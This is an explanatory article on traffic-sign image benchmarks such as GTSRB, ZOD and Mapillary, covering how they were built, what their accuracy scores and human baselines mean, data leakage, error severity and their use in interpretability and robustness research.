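# Traffic-sign image benchmarks as testbeds for interpretability and robustness research

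## Why researchers study models on traffic signs

Traffic-sign recognition means identifying the road sign in a camera image. Driver-assistance systems need it to display the speed limit in force, and automated vehicles need it to obey priority rules. Researchers also often use road signs to study neural networks, which are models that learn from labelled examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. They train a network on images of signs, then try to explain how it arrives at its output or find out how it fails. The images very often come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a 2011 collection of 51,840 small pictures of German signs in 43 classes.

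Researchers use traffic-sign classification as a testbed because they understand the task well enough to judge a new method on it before relying on the method elsewhere. For example, to check a program that marks the part of an image that led a network to its answer, researchers need some idea of what the network should have used. A useful testbed therefore has undisputed labels, a modest number of classes that differ in ways a person can describe, and errors that are easy to interpret.

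Training a model also has to take little compute, because one study may need dozens of models. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, trained five kinds of network several times each and then retrained them in three different ways. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) is based on more than 100 trained classifiers. Small images make it practical to train that many. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a yearly competition for software that proves properties of networks. Its traffic-sign task uses images of 30 to 64 pixels a side and networks of 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, while another task uses ordinary web photographs and a network of 138 million parameters.

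### What makes a stop sign a stop sign

Sign labels are unusually certain because the classes come from law. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals (consolidated text in Riigi Teataja, the Estonian state gazette) attaches a duty to each priority sign. At a give-way sign, drivers must give way to vehicles on the road they are approaching. At a stop sign, they must also stop before entering the intersection. An annex specifies how the signs look. The give-way sign is a triangle pointing down, white or yellow with a red border and no symbol. The familiar stop sign is a red octagon with the word STOP in white. A German 60 speed limit sign is a white disc with a red border and the number 60.

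A researcher can write down what a correct explanation would include before training anything. For a stop sign, it would include the octagon, the red background or the word "stop". If an explanation highlights a hedge behind the sign, something is wrong with either the network or the explanation method. Dankworth and colleagues write such knowledge as logical rules: "red and octagonal" implies "stop sign", and "not octagonal" implies "not a stop sign". *CARE* (2022), a paper on classifiers with provable robustness, does something similar for 12 types of German sign, with 20 hand-written checks such as IsOctagon() and IsCircle().

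These rules have two limits. First, they identify which features are legitimate, but not which of them a given network uses. Among the 43 GTSRB classes, only the stop sign is octagonal and only the stop sign carries the word STOP, so a network could rely on either feature alone and answer correctly every time. Second, some rules don't hold in every country. The convention lets each state choose between two stop sign designs, and the other design is a disc with a red border and a red triangle inside it. The rule that a non-octagonal sign can't be a stop sign therefore holds on German roads but not under the convention as a whole.

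### The reasons that authors give

*Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest explanation for choosing traffic signs. Its semantic embeddings translate a network's internal activity into a list of attributes that a person can read. The researchers wanted to catch wrong answers by comparing that list with known facts about each class. This required classes with describable attributes, and they thought sensible ones would be difficult to formulate for MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR (tiny photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects). They considered the traffic-sign benchmark GTSRB "a natural fit" because attributes are easy to formulate and sign classification is "a good example of a safety-critical application".

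Brunner and colleagues describe each sign by five groups of attributes: 5 shapes, 4 colours, crossed out or not, 29 pictograms and 9 values for the number. A speed limit of 60 becomes "round, red, not crossed out, number, 60". The groups allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 29 × 9 = 10,440 combinations, of which at most 43 belong to a real class, so a garbled list of attributes has a good chance of matching no sign. For example, their classifier took some "end of no overtaking" signs for "no overtaking", and the attribute list came out as "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number", which fits no German sign. The word "red" also pointed to a likely cause, since the images had red colour fringes from the camera lens, a defect that seemed mostly absent from the training images.

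They also had a practical reason. They call GTSRB a rather simple task, and a small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.27% accuracy on it. That left roughly 100 errors among 12,630 test images, few enough for a person to look through.

Dankworth and colleagues chose GTSRB and MNIST because rules can describe both. They built their digit rules from simple geometric parts, which suggests that the difficulty Brunner and colleagues saw in digits is a matter of degree. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of computer-generated German signs for work on explanation and robustness. Its reasons for using signs are that many recognition methods already exist, the applications still matter, and the task has a "relatively controlled scope". Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who proposed the competition's traffic-sign task, cite road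 safety, since signs manage traffic and deliberately altered or partly hidden signs can mislead a vision system.

Most of these reasons are about convenience, and the papers support them because attributes proved easy to write and small networks were enough. The safety argument is instead about what sign recognition is used for, and accuracy on GTSRB does not test it.

### Signs beside digits, photographs and medical scans

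Road signs occupy a middle position among the image collections that researchers commonly use.

| Images | Number of classes | Where the label comes from | What an error costs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | The digit the writer meant, usually legible | Depends on the use, for instance a misrouted letter |
| Web photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 in the standard version | A person's choice of one name for a picture that may show several things | Usually little |
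| Medical scans | Varies, often a handful | A doctor's reading, which a colleague may dispute, or a laboratory test | Possibly a missed disease |
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 43 | A legal catalogue of signs | From nothing to a collision, depending on which signs the model confuses |

Digit labels are as certain as traffic-sign labels, and training on digits takes even less compute, but a misread digit has no consequence until somebody specifies a use. Misread medical scans do have consequences, but the correct label is often uncertain. When a network and a doctor disagree about a shadow on a lung, it may take a biopsy to settle who was right, whereas a driver can check a sign by looking at it. ImageNet has far more variety than the other collections, but nobody could define its classes in a short list of attributes.

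### The basic terms

A *classifier* assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop". In sign research, the image is normally a *crop*, a small piece of a camera frame that contains one sign. A *detector* works earlier, finding the signs in the full frame. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) points out that signs in GTSRB fill most of the image, so an algorithm only has to name them. In full road scenes, a sign often covers less than 1% of the picture, according to *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). The Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD, 2023) contains these harder full scenes, taken in 14 European countries, with signs in 156 classes.

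*Interpretability* is the study of how a model reaches its output, in terms that a person can follow. Tracing the overtaking error to red colour fringes is an example. *Robustness* is the degree to which the output stays correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a robust classifier still recognises a stop sign in the rain.

An *attribution map* scores each pixel in an image by how much it contributed to a model's decision. On a 60 speed-limit sign, the digit 6 should score highly because it is the only thing that distinguishes the sign from those for 50, 70 or 80. The give-way sign is an awkward case because it differs from a warning triangle only in pointing downwards and having an empty middle, and it is not obvious which pixels should score highly when the evidence is a missing symbol.

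Attribution maps can help expose a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with what the sign means. Dankworth and colleagues deliberately created one by pasting a small coloured rectangle, tied to the class, into GTSRB images. They measured its effect with the F1 score, which combines missed and false assignments and runs from 0 to 1. The effect differed between networks. A vision transformer scored 0.917 on the original images after ordinary training, but 0.132 after training on the images with rectangles. A small convolutional network's score hardly changed (0.985 and 0.989).

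*Distribution shift* is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets later. Eraşcu and Postovan took a network trained on German signs and tested it on Belgian and Chinese ones, keeping only the classes that the collections share. Accuracy fell from 96.45% to 88.17% on the Belgian signs and 81.50% on the Chinese signs. Sign design, cameras and the mix of classes all changed at once, so the drop has no single cause. The Austrian and German comparison isolates the effect of sign design. It uses synthetic images to test how well classifiers trained on one country's pictograms recognize pictograms of a foreign design.

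An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake but a person still reads it correctly. The attacker usually starts with an image *x* that the classifier *f* correctly labels *y*, and looks for the smallest change *ε* such that *f*(*x* + *ε*) ≠ *y*. Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a specific one, such as "speed limit 60" for a stop sign. Dankworth and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the pixels in many small steps, each in a direction that makes an error more likely. One small network's F1 score fell from 0.968 on ordinary GTSRB images to 0.057 on the altered ones. The researchers had chosen the size of the permitted change, 0.3, using handwritten digits and kept it for the signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a person would probably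 notice a change that large. The result is therefore good evidence that the network is fragile, but weaker evidence that changes too small to notice would fool it.

### A safety task and a safety measurement

Accuracy and F1 don't measure the consequences of a confusion on the road. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues describe every GTSRB class by 43 visual features and count how many of them differ between two classes. In their first version, the give-way sign differs from most warning triangles only in the symbol. If the model misses the symbol on a slippery-road sign, it outputs "give way", which they regard as a potentially hazardous error. The pedestrian and children-crossing signs also differ in one feature, but they expect confusing these to be harmless. They add that the severity of an error ultimately depends on what the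 rest of the vehicle does with the output. For example, the scheme records which digits appear on a sign, so a model that misses the 1 in a limit of 120 outputs a limit of 20. This could cause sudden braking on a motorway if the car acts on the limit, but would only confuse the driver if the car just displays it.

Researchers also adapt the benchmark to their methods, sometimes in ways that weaken its link to driving. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) studies classifiers that first predict a sign's colour, shape, symbol and text. Some GTSRB classes differ in just one of these attributes, so a single wrong attribute can turn one class into another, and the paper's robustness guarantee then tolerates no wrong attributes. To widen the gaps between classes, the paper introduces a subset of GTSRB that merges similar signs, with eight speed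 limits from 20 to 120 in one class. This is a reasonable way to test the theory, but a classifier could score perfectly on the subset without being able to tell 30 from 120.

A benchmark for a safety-related task does not necessarily measure safety. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that high benchmark accuracy does not necessarily imply robust performance in real driving, where models may fail on, for example, foreign designs, rare classes, and blurred or hidden signs. The classifier is also only one part of a car's sign recognition system, which includes the camera, a detector, some memory of earlier frames, and a display or a link to the brakes. Each of these other parts can correct the classifier's mistakes or add its own. How much a result on sign crops reveals about the whole system depends on how researchers obtained it, and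 differs between a benchmark score, a mathematical proof and a test on a moving car.

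## How GTSRB was built and what its scores mean

A GTSRB score is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly. The best classifiers have scored above 99% since 2011, slightly better than people did on the same images. The usefulness of such a score depends on which signs the test contains, how many different signs there are, and how mistakes are counted.

### From ten hours of video to 51,840 crops

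The Institut für Neuroinformatik at Ruhr University Bochum built the dataset for a competition at the 2011 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. According to *Man vs. Computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about 10 hours of video at 25 frames a second while driving on different types of German road, always in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. Annotators then marked and labelled the signs, producing 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes.

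All the images of one physical sign form a track, and each sign has only one track. The researchers reduced the collection with three rules:

1. Drop every track that has fewer than 30 images.
2. Drop every class that has fewer than nine tracks.
3. From each track with more than 30 images, keep 30 at equal intervals.

This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. Since every remaining track has exactly 30 images, the dataset contains 1,728 physical signs (arithmetic).

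The third rule corrects for the speed of the car. Tracks ranged from about 5 to 250 images, and the long ones came from signs that the car passed slowly, so their consecutive images were nearly identical. Keeping them all would have added little variety and overrepresented the classes that are common in slow traffic, such as stop, give way and low speed limits. The researchers still kept 30 images per sign because a sign's appearance changes a lot over a whole track. It starts out small and coarse, may end up blurred by motion, and can change in lighting and angle.

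The signs range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. Each crop includes a margin of 10% around the sign, or at least 5 pixels, so a network's input contains a thin strip of background unless researchers trim it off. The annotations give the sign's exact position for this purpose.

Finally, the researchers randomly divided the data into a basic training set (50%), a validation set (25%) for comparing models during development, and a test set (25%). They kept the class proportions equal across the sets and put all images from a track in the same set. The basic training and validation sets together form the official training set, with 1,307 signs, and the test set has the other 421 (calculated). They also shuffled the test images and removed the track information. Otherwise, an entrant could have used a sharp image of a sign to label blurred ones from the same track.

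### What the construction leaves out

GTSRB has no images taken at night, in summer or in midwinter. It also has no signs that the camera recorded only briefly. If the annotators labelled every frame, 30 images at 25 frames a second span 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres. The first rule therefore probably removed signs that a lorry or a bend hid until late, and probably removed more signs on fast roads than in towns. This is an inference from the rule, because Stallkamp and colleagues don't list the tracks they dropped. The first two rules together removed 688 of the 2,416 signs (28%).

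The second rule removed rare signs. The annotators found 70 classes, but the benchmark includes only 43 of them, and a car on the same roads would still encounter the other 27. A classifier trained on GTSRB has no correct label for those signs, because every crop shows one of the 43 classes and the benchmark has no "none of these" class.

The dataset also contains images from only one drive past each sign, so no sign appears both in sunshine and in rain, or both clean and covered in stickers. If a classifier fails on a wet, faded sign, researchers can't tell from the benchmark whether the rain or the fading caused the error.

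### The competition and the human baseline

The competition had two rounds. In the online round in January 2011, teams had three days to classify the validation images and could see their scores immediately. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) that a few teams submitted large numbers of results, apparently from the same method with slightly different settings. Choosing settings by their score on the test images makes a method look better than it is, so the organisers limited each team to ten submissions. They also couldn't rule out that somebody had labelled the images by hand.

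The final in August 2011 avoided both problems. According to the news archive on the competition website, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, the teams received new images at the conference, had about 80 minutes to run their classifiers, and could submit one result. Nobody could tune a method on those images beforehand, so the scores from the final are unusually trustworthy. The organisers published the correct labels three weeks later, and everyone who has used the test set since then could check their errors while developing a method.

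Stallkamp and colleagues measured human performance on the final test set in two experiments. In the first, 32 people classified random batches of 400 images, and each image went to only one person. They saw the original crop, an enlarged version, and an enlarged version with more contrast, then clicked a button to choose the class. Their combined accuracy was 98.84%. Individual scores varied, partly because some people received harder images.

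In the second experiment, eight candidates classified the same 500 validation images. The best of them then classified all 12,630 test images over several sessions, 99.22% of them correctly.

| Result in the 2011 final | Accuracy | Errors in 12,630 images (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of 25 convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 147 |
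| Single convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest (500 decision trees) | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear classifier | 95.68% | 546 |

The winning committee came from the Swiss research institute IDSIA. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) describe how they built it in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They prepared five versions of the training images, the original and four with adjusted brightness or contrast, and trained five networks on each. For a new image, the committee averages the probabilities that its 25 networks assign to each class and picks the class with the highest average. Training took 37 hours on four graphics cards.

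The linear classifier was the organisers' baseline. It learns from a precomputed summary of the edge directions in each part of the image, rather than from the pixels themselves. This simple method still classifies more than 95% of the images correctly, which suggests that most GTSRB images are easy and that the competition was mainly over the last few per cent.

Cireşan and colleagues write that humans made twice as many errors as their committee. This is true of the average person (147 errors against 68), but the best person made only about 1.5 times as many. Later papers have sometimes confused the two baselines. For example, *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) gives the average human accuracy, 98.84%, as the best. A classifier with 99% accuracy would beat that figure but still be less accurate than the best person, who was the only one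 to do the whole test.

Both baselines also measure something narrower than how well drivers read signs. Stallkamp and colleagues note that the task was unfamiliar to their subjects and did not reflect real traffic, where drivers see a sign for longer and know what kind of road they are on. Some human errors in the online round were accidental. The program moved on as soon as a person clicked, and some of the 36 participants reported double-clicking by mistake. The researchers planned to fix this for the final.

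### Different mistakes

Stallkamp and colleagues also report accuracy for six groups of similar signs.

| Group | Committee | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% |
| End of a restriction | 99.72% | 98.89% |
| Mandatory (blue discs) | 99.89% | 100% |
| Danger (triangles) | 99.07% | 99.21% |
| Signs with a unique look, such as stop | 99.22% | 100% |

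The committee's lead comes mostly from speed-limit signs, which make up about a third of the dataset. These signs account for more than 70% of the best person's errors, mainly in small images where one digit looks like another. Most of that person's other errors were on danger signs with similar symbols. An exclamation mark can look like a traffic light at low resolution, and a winding road like a leaping deer.

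People made almost no errors on signs with a distinctive shape, but the committee made some of its most surprising errors on these signs. A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of its errors. The committee misclassified about half of the images in that track because the camera had overexposed them and the yellow centre was mostly gone. A person can still recognise the sign by its outline, since no other class is a diamond. The committee presumably relied on colour more than a person would, although the errors alone can't prove this. It also failed on a few signs with reflections or graffiti, and on two that the annotators had marked inaccurately. Stallkamp and colleagues say people classify all of these easily.

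Image size affected people and networks differently too. The best person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels, and the average person made none above 75 pixels. All the algorithms became less accurate again on the largest images, which were taken close to the sign, where the car's motion causes blur or a double image. The researchers caution that the dataset has few images of this size, so one misread track can lower the accuracy noticeably.

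The errors of the simpler methods are often easy to trace to the information they used. In the online round, most algorithms used edge directions without colour and mistook blue mandatory signs for speed limits, which are also round. The one leading team that used colour almost eliminated this confusion. The signs for "pass on the right" and "pass on the left" had an additional problem because they usually stand close to the ground, where people can easily reach them with stickers and spray paint.

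Cireşan and colleagues found that their committee's second choice was correct in over 80% of its 68 errors, and that the probability assigned to the wrong first choice tended to be low. Rejecting the 1% of images with a confidence below 0.51 reduced the error rate from 0.54% on all images to 0.24% on the rest. Getting down to a single error required rejecting 6.67% of the images, or about 840. This suggests that low confidence is a useful warning of errors on these images. However, the researchers chose both thresholds after seeing the errors on the test set, so the thresholds might work less well on new signs.

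### The leaderboard today

The official leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, has nine entries. A team from Seville is first with 99.71%, using a convolutional network with three spatial transformers, which learn to shift, rotate or rescale the image before the network classifies it. The 2011 committee is second, and a 2017 method based on colour-sensitive filters is third with 98.97%. The fourth entry, "human performance", is the average human score of 98.84%. The best person's score, 99.22%, is not listed but would be third.

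The table will not change much, because the institute stopped accepting submissions in July 2020. Newer scores appear only in papers, where researchers evaluate their own methods on labels they already have. A single small network from Brunner and colleagues scores 99.27%, which would place it third on this table and above the best person. With scores this high, the benchmark leaves little room for telling good classifiers apart.

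### A test set of 421 signs

Stallkamp and colleagues tested the small difference between the committee's score and the best person's with McNemar's test, which considers only the images that exactly one of them got right. They obtained *p* = 0.014, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the two were equally good.

However, the test assumes that the images are independent, and images of the same sign are not. A sticker that covers half of a sign appears in all 30 images of it. The test set has 12,630 images but only 12,630 / 30 = 421 signs. A classifier that misreads all 30 images of one sign loses 30 / 12,630 = 0.24 percentage points, which equals the gap between the committee and the best person. The gap between the committee and the current leader is 0.25 points, also about one sign.

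The committee's errors were spread over many signs, and it beat the best person despite the overexposed diamond, so these gaps didn't necessarily come from one sign. But one more or one fewer hard sign in the test set could have halved or closed the gap, and the *p*-value does not account for this.

The same problem limits what a perfect score could prove. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate *p* and gets *n* independent test cases right. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* successes and no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*. For GTSRB, this gives two very different bounds (arithmetic):

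- If all images were independent, the error rate would be below 3 / 12,630, or about 0.02%.
- If only the signs are independent, it would be below 3 / 421, or about 0.7%.

The truth lies somewhere in between, because the images in a track do vary. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of images per sign and *ρ* measures how strongly errors on the same sign go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all images right or all wrong). With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.3, a value picked only for illustration, the 12,630 images are worth about 1,300 independent ones, and the bound becomes 0.23%. The real *ρ* depends on the classifier, but it isn't zero for the committee. At an error rate of 0.54%, independent errors would put an average of 0.16 errors in a track, while the overexposed sign had at least 11 (arithmetic).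 Anyone who wants to estimate *ρ* must first work out which test images belong together, since the organisers removed that information.

Even 0.7% is an optimistic bound for driving, because the training and test signs come from the same ten hours of video. They were filmed with the same camera, in the same country and in the weather of the same three months.

Results for individual classes are even weaker evidence. A class needed only nine tracks to stay in the dataset, and about a quarter of those, or two, would be in the test set. An accuracy of 50% on one of the rarest classes may therefore mean that the network read one sign correctly and one incorrectly. An average class has about ten test signs (421 / 43), so if errors affect whole tracks, each misread sign lowers the class's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

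### When images of one sign land in both training and test

The rule that keeps each track in one set is easy to break by accident. Suppose a researcher pools all GTSRB images and randomly puts 80% into training and 20% into testing. On average, 23 of the other 29 images of a test image's sign will then be in the training set, and the chance that none are is less than one in 10²⁰ (arithmetic). The network will have trained on photos of the same sign, with the same scratches and the same hedge behind it, perhaps taken a fraction of a second earlier. This overlap, called data leakage, lets the network classify the test image correctly by recognising that particular sign, without having learned what the class looks like in general.

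Leakage matters for explanations as well as for scores. With a random split, the hedge also identifies the sign in the test images, so a network that relies on this shortcut gets a high score. The hedge would not help it with a new sign under the official split.

Stallkamp and colleagues considered this problem when reviewing earlier work. For example, a 2010 study reported 95.5% accuracy on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs, but its random split preserved only the class proportions, so they could not tell whether the training and test sets were independent. The official GTSRB test set does not have this problem, but a researcher can still cause leakage by choosing validation images at random from the training set. The final test score remains valid, but the researcher may choose the wrong model, because a model can score well on the validation images by memorising individual signs. The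 organisers' validation set avoids this by keeping tracks together.

No published study seems to have measured the effect directly on GTSRB by training and testing the same network under both kinds of split. In studies on other images, the effect ranges from modest to very large.

The cleanest comparison comes from a medical imaging paper, *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022). It is about optical coherence tomography, which produces many cross-sectional images of the same tissue. The paper trained one type of network on several datasets, splitting the data either by image or by patient or scan volume. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Splitting by image inflated the coefficient by 0.07, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the dataset.

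*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) compares validation scores with scores on a separate test set for models that locate objects in images. On a wheat dataset, a model scored 80.0 out of 100 in validation after a random split, but 61.5 on the test set. With a split that kept related images together, the validation score was 70.0 and the test score was 62.5. The second split hardly changed the model's test performance, but it made the validation score a much more realistic estimate of that performance. The remaining gap of 7.5 points probably has other causes, such as harder test images.

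Driving data has the same weakness. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) found almost identical pictures in the training and test parts of one split of KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. By the paper's count, more than 10,000 studies have used KITTI. When the researchers deliberately leaked 10–20% of the data into a clean split of a second driving dataset, performance rose markedly.

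For strong GTSRB classifiers, the inflation can't be large in percentage points, because a network with 99.5% accuracy has only half a point left to gain. But the inflation could still remove most of the remaining errors, which robustness researchers want to study. It could be much larger for weak classifiers or small training sets.

Other collections of signs and signals follow the same rule as GTSRB. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) presents a dataset that keeps all images of a physical sign together, in either the training set or the test set. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends keeping each sequence within a single split for FRSign, a dataset of French railway signals. This is even more important for FRSign than for GTSRB, because FRSign has only 400 sequences, the longest with 5,200 images.

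### Every error counts the same

GTSRB uses the 0/1 loss, which counts every wrong answer equally, so its scores do not reflect how serious an error is. Suppose one classifier mistakes two school-crossing signs for bicycle-crossing signs, and another reads two speed limits of 20 as 70. If each classifier misreads all 30 images of both signs and makes no other errors, both have 60 errors and an accuracy of 99.52%.

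Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, found both confusions among the frequent errors of networks they trained. They consider the first fairly harmless, since both signs call for caution, but the second could make an automated car accelerate far beyond the limit. Using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, they calculate the risk of each confusion as *R* = *P* × *S*, its probability times its severity. The two imaginary classifiers have the same *P* but very different *S*. Gao and colleagues then use such risks to weight the votes of three networks in a joint decision.

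Weighting errors by severity is difficult because someone has to choose the severities. These depend on what the car does with the classifier's answer, as Heidemann and colleagues pointed out about misread speed limits, and cropped images don't show this. Counting all errors equally is at least simple and leaves no room for argument, which is an advantage in a competition.

Stallkamp and colleagues say that every sign is equally important, however often it appears. But a score that counts images gives common signs more influence. Speed-limit signs account for about a third of the score, while one of the rarest classes, with 60 test images, accounts for less than 0.5%. A classifier that got every image in that class wrong and all the others right would score 99.52%, slightly more than the winning committee.

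An alternative is to average the accuracies of the 43 classes. The same classifier would then score only 97.7%, because it fails completely on one class. But the rarest classes have only about two test signs each, so misreading one of those signs would lower the average by 1.2 points, compared with 0.24 points for the official score (our calculation).

Balancing the training data doesn't solve this problem either. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) gave every class 400 training images by discarding some from the common classes and adding rotated, shifted and zoomed copies to the rare ones. A class with nine tracks has about seven signs for training, or 210 images, so the other 190 are altered copies showing the same seven signs.

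## How ZOD and other large datasets differ from GTSRB

GTSRB contains many pictures of a small number of signs, all taken on daytime drives in one country. Newer datasets contain whole road scenes from far more places and conditions, often with only one picture of each sign. This makes them better suited to research on how well classifiers work across such variation. But researchers have to crop the signs from the scenes themselves, and how they do this can affect the results.

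### 100,000 scenes from 14 countries

The Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD) comes from Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops software for automated driving. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh et al., 2023) describes how several cars with identical sensors drove around Europe for two years. From the recordings, the researchers picked 100,000 single camera frames in 14 countries, from northern Sweden to Italy, to vary the place, weather, traffic and light. Almost 20,000 frames show night scenes, and others show rain, fog or snow. ZOD also has 1,473 sequences of 20 seconds and 29 drives of a few minutes, but the single frames are the main source of sign images.

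Annotators drew a box around each of 446,000 signs and assigned it one of 156 classes. They also recorded how much of the sign was hidden and whether it was electronic. The electronic label is useful for research on explanations because electronic speed limit signs often have light digits on a dark background, so a rule that every speed limit sign is a white disc would be wrong for them.

The annotators also marked signs they couldn't read and signs outside the list of classes. Researchers can use the unlisted signs to test whether a classifier flags unfamiliar signs, which they can't do with GTSRB alone.

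ZOD groups signs into classes by meaning, such as "slippery road", so one class can include several national designs. For example, warning triangles have a yellow background in Sweden and a white one in Germany. A classifier has to learn to put both designs in the same class, and a list of correct attributes for that class has to allow both colours.

ZOD is particularly useful for studying distribution shift. All the cars had the same type of camera, and each frame comes with its time, place, weather and road type. A researcher could therefore train a network on clear days and test it on snowy ones without changing the camera, whereas the camera did change in Eraşcu and Postovan's test on foreign signs. The mix of classes can still differ between two parts of ZOD, so a careful comparison would use the same number of signs from each class in both.

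### The Mapillary dataset and the size of the numbers

The closest comparison is the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which consists of photos that the public uploaded to the street-imagery platform Mapillary. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) set a target share for each continent, such as 20% for Europe and 10% for Africa. They also chose images taken far from each other, to avoid showing the same sign repeatedly. The first version had 313 classes, and the version they published in 2020 had 400.

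| | GTSRB | ZOD | Mapillary (2020 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 43 | 156 | 400 |
| Signs | 51,840 crops of 1,728 physical signs | 446,000 | 354,154, many without one of the 400 classes |
| Countries | Germany | 14 in Europe | Worldwide |
| Conditions | Daytime, three months of one year | Day, twilight and night, clear weather to snow, two years | Varied weather and light, many kinds of camera |
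| Licence | Free to download | Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0, commercial use allowed | Free for academic research |

The licences matter most to companies. Users must apply to Zenseact for access to ZOD, and the licence allows commercial use if users share adapted versions of the data on the same terms. When the Mapillary dataset launched, Sifted's *Training driverless cars just got a whole lot easier* reported that access required a licence fee, which presumably applied to commercial users.

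Sign counts are hard to compare across these datasets because Mapillary's total includes many signs without a specific class. In 2023, before Zhao and colleagues presented TS-1M, Alibeigi and colleagues described ZOD as the largest sign dataset to date, with more than twice as many labelled signs as Mapillary's 206,000. Only 70,428 of the Mapillary signs have one of its 400 classes. The rest include direction signs, signs outside the list, and signs that are too small, blurred or hidden to classify. In Mapillary's first version, unclassifiable signs made up a third of all boxes (85,122 of 257,543).

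Alibeigi and colleagues don't report how many of ZOD's 446,000 signs are unreadable or unlisted. ZOD has about six times as many usable signs as the public part of the Mapillary dataset if every sign has a specific class, but only about twice as many if the share of unreadable or unlisted signs is the same as in Mapillary (own calculation).

TT100K, a Chinese dataset of 100,000 images, has signs in only 10,000 of them, and only 45 of its 221 classes have more than 100 examples, according to Ertler and colleagues. A Russian dataset has 104,358 labels on signs in video frames, but they cover only 15,630 physical signs.

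Variety has measurable benefits. Ertler and colleagues trained detectors on TT100K and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more signs with fewer false alarms. A detector first trained on ordinary web photographs scored 91.3, while one first trained on the Mapillary images scored 97.6. The gain was largest for small signs, from 84.0 to 93.1. The experiment tested only detection, so it doesn't show that a classifier would gain as much.

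### Cutting signs out of the frames

To turn ZOD into a dataset like GTSRB, a researcher has to:

1. Find the frames that have sign annotations, since some have none.
2. Take the four outermost points of each sign and cut out the rectangle around them, with or without a margin.
3. Remove unsuitable signs, such as unreadable ones.
4. Scale all crops to the size that the network expects.
5. Divide the crops into training, validation and test sets.

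The third step requires a minimum size, and this depends on how many pixels a sign fills. ZOD's camera has 3,848 pixels across a field of view of 120 degrees, or about 32 pixels per degree. A sign that is 0.6 m wide, a common size for round signs, covers an angle of about 0.6/*d* radians at a distance of *d* metres. Its width in pixels is therefore about

(3,848 / 120) × (180 / π) × (0.6 / *d*) ≈ 1,100 / *d*.

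This gives 22 pixels at 50 m and 11 pixels at 100 m.

The estimate is rough because the camera has a fisheye lens, which may not spread pixels evenly across its field of view. Three standard fisheye formulas give 20 to 23 pixels for a sign 50 m away in the middle of the image. An ordinary lens with the same field of view would give only 13. Each frame comes with camera calibration data, so a researcher can calculate a more exact figure.

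ZOD's wide view offsets much of the benefit of its 8-megapixel camera. According to Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* (2011), a page about a collection of Swedish signs, a 90 cm sign was about 50 pixels wide at 30 m through a lens with a 41-degree view. The formula above gives 55 pixels for ZOD, only slightly more.

The smallest signs in GTSRB are 15 pixels wide, the width of a 0.6 m sign at about 73 m in ZOD. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) studies Mapillary crops and keeps only those whose shorter side is at least 32 pixels. In ZOD, this limit would exclude 0.6 m signs more than about 34 m away, a distance that a car covers in just under a second at 130 km/h. The limit is reasonable for testing explanations, because a person can check what is on the sign, but it removes the distant signs that a fast car most needs to read early.

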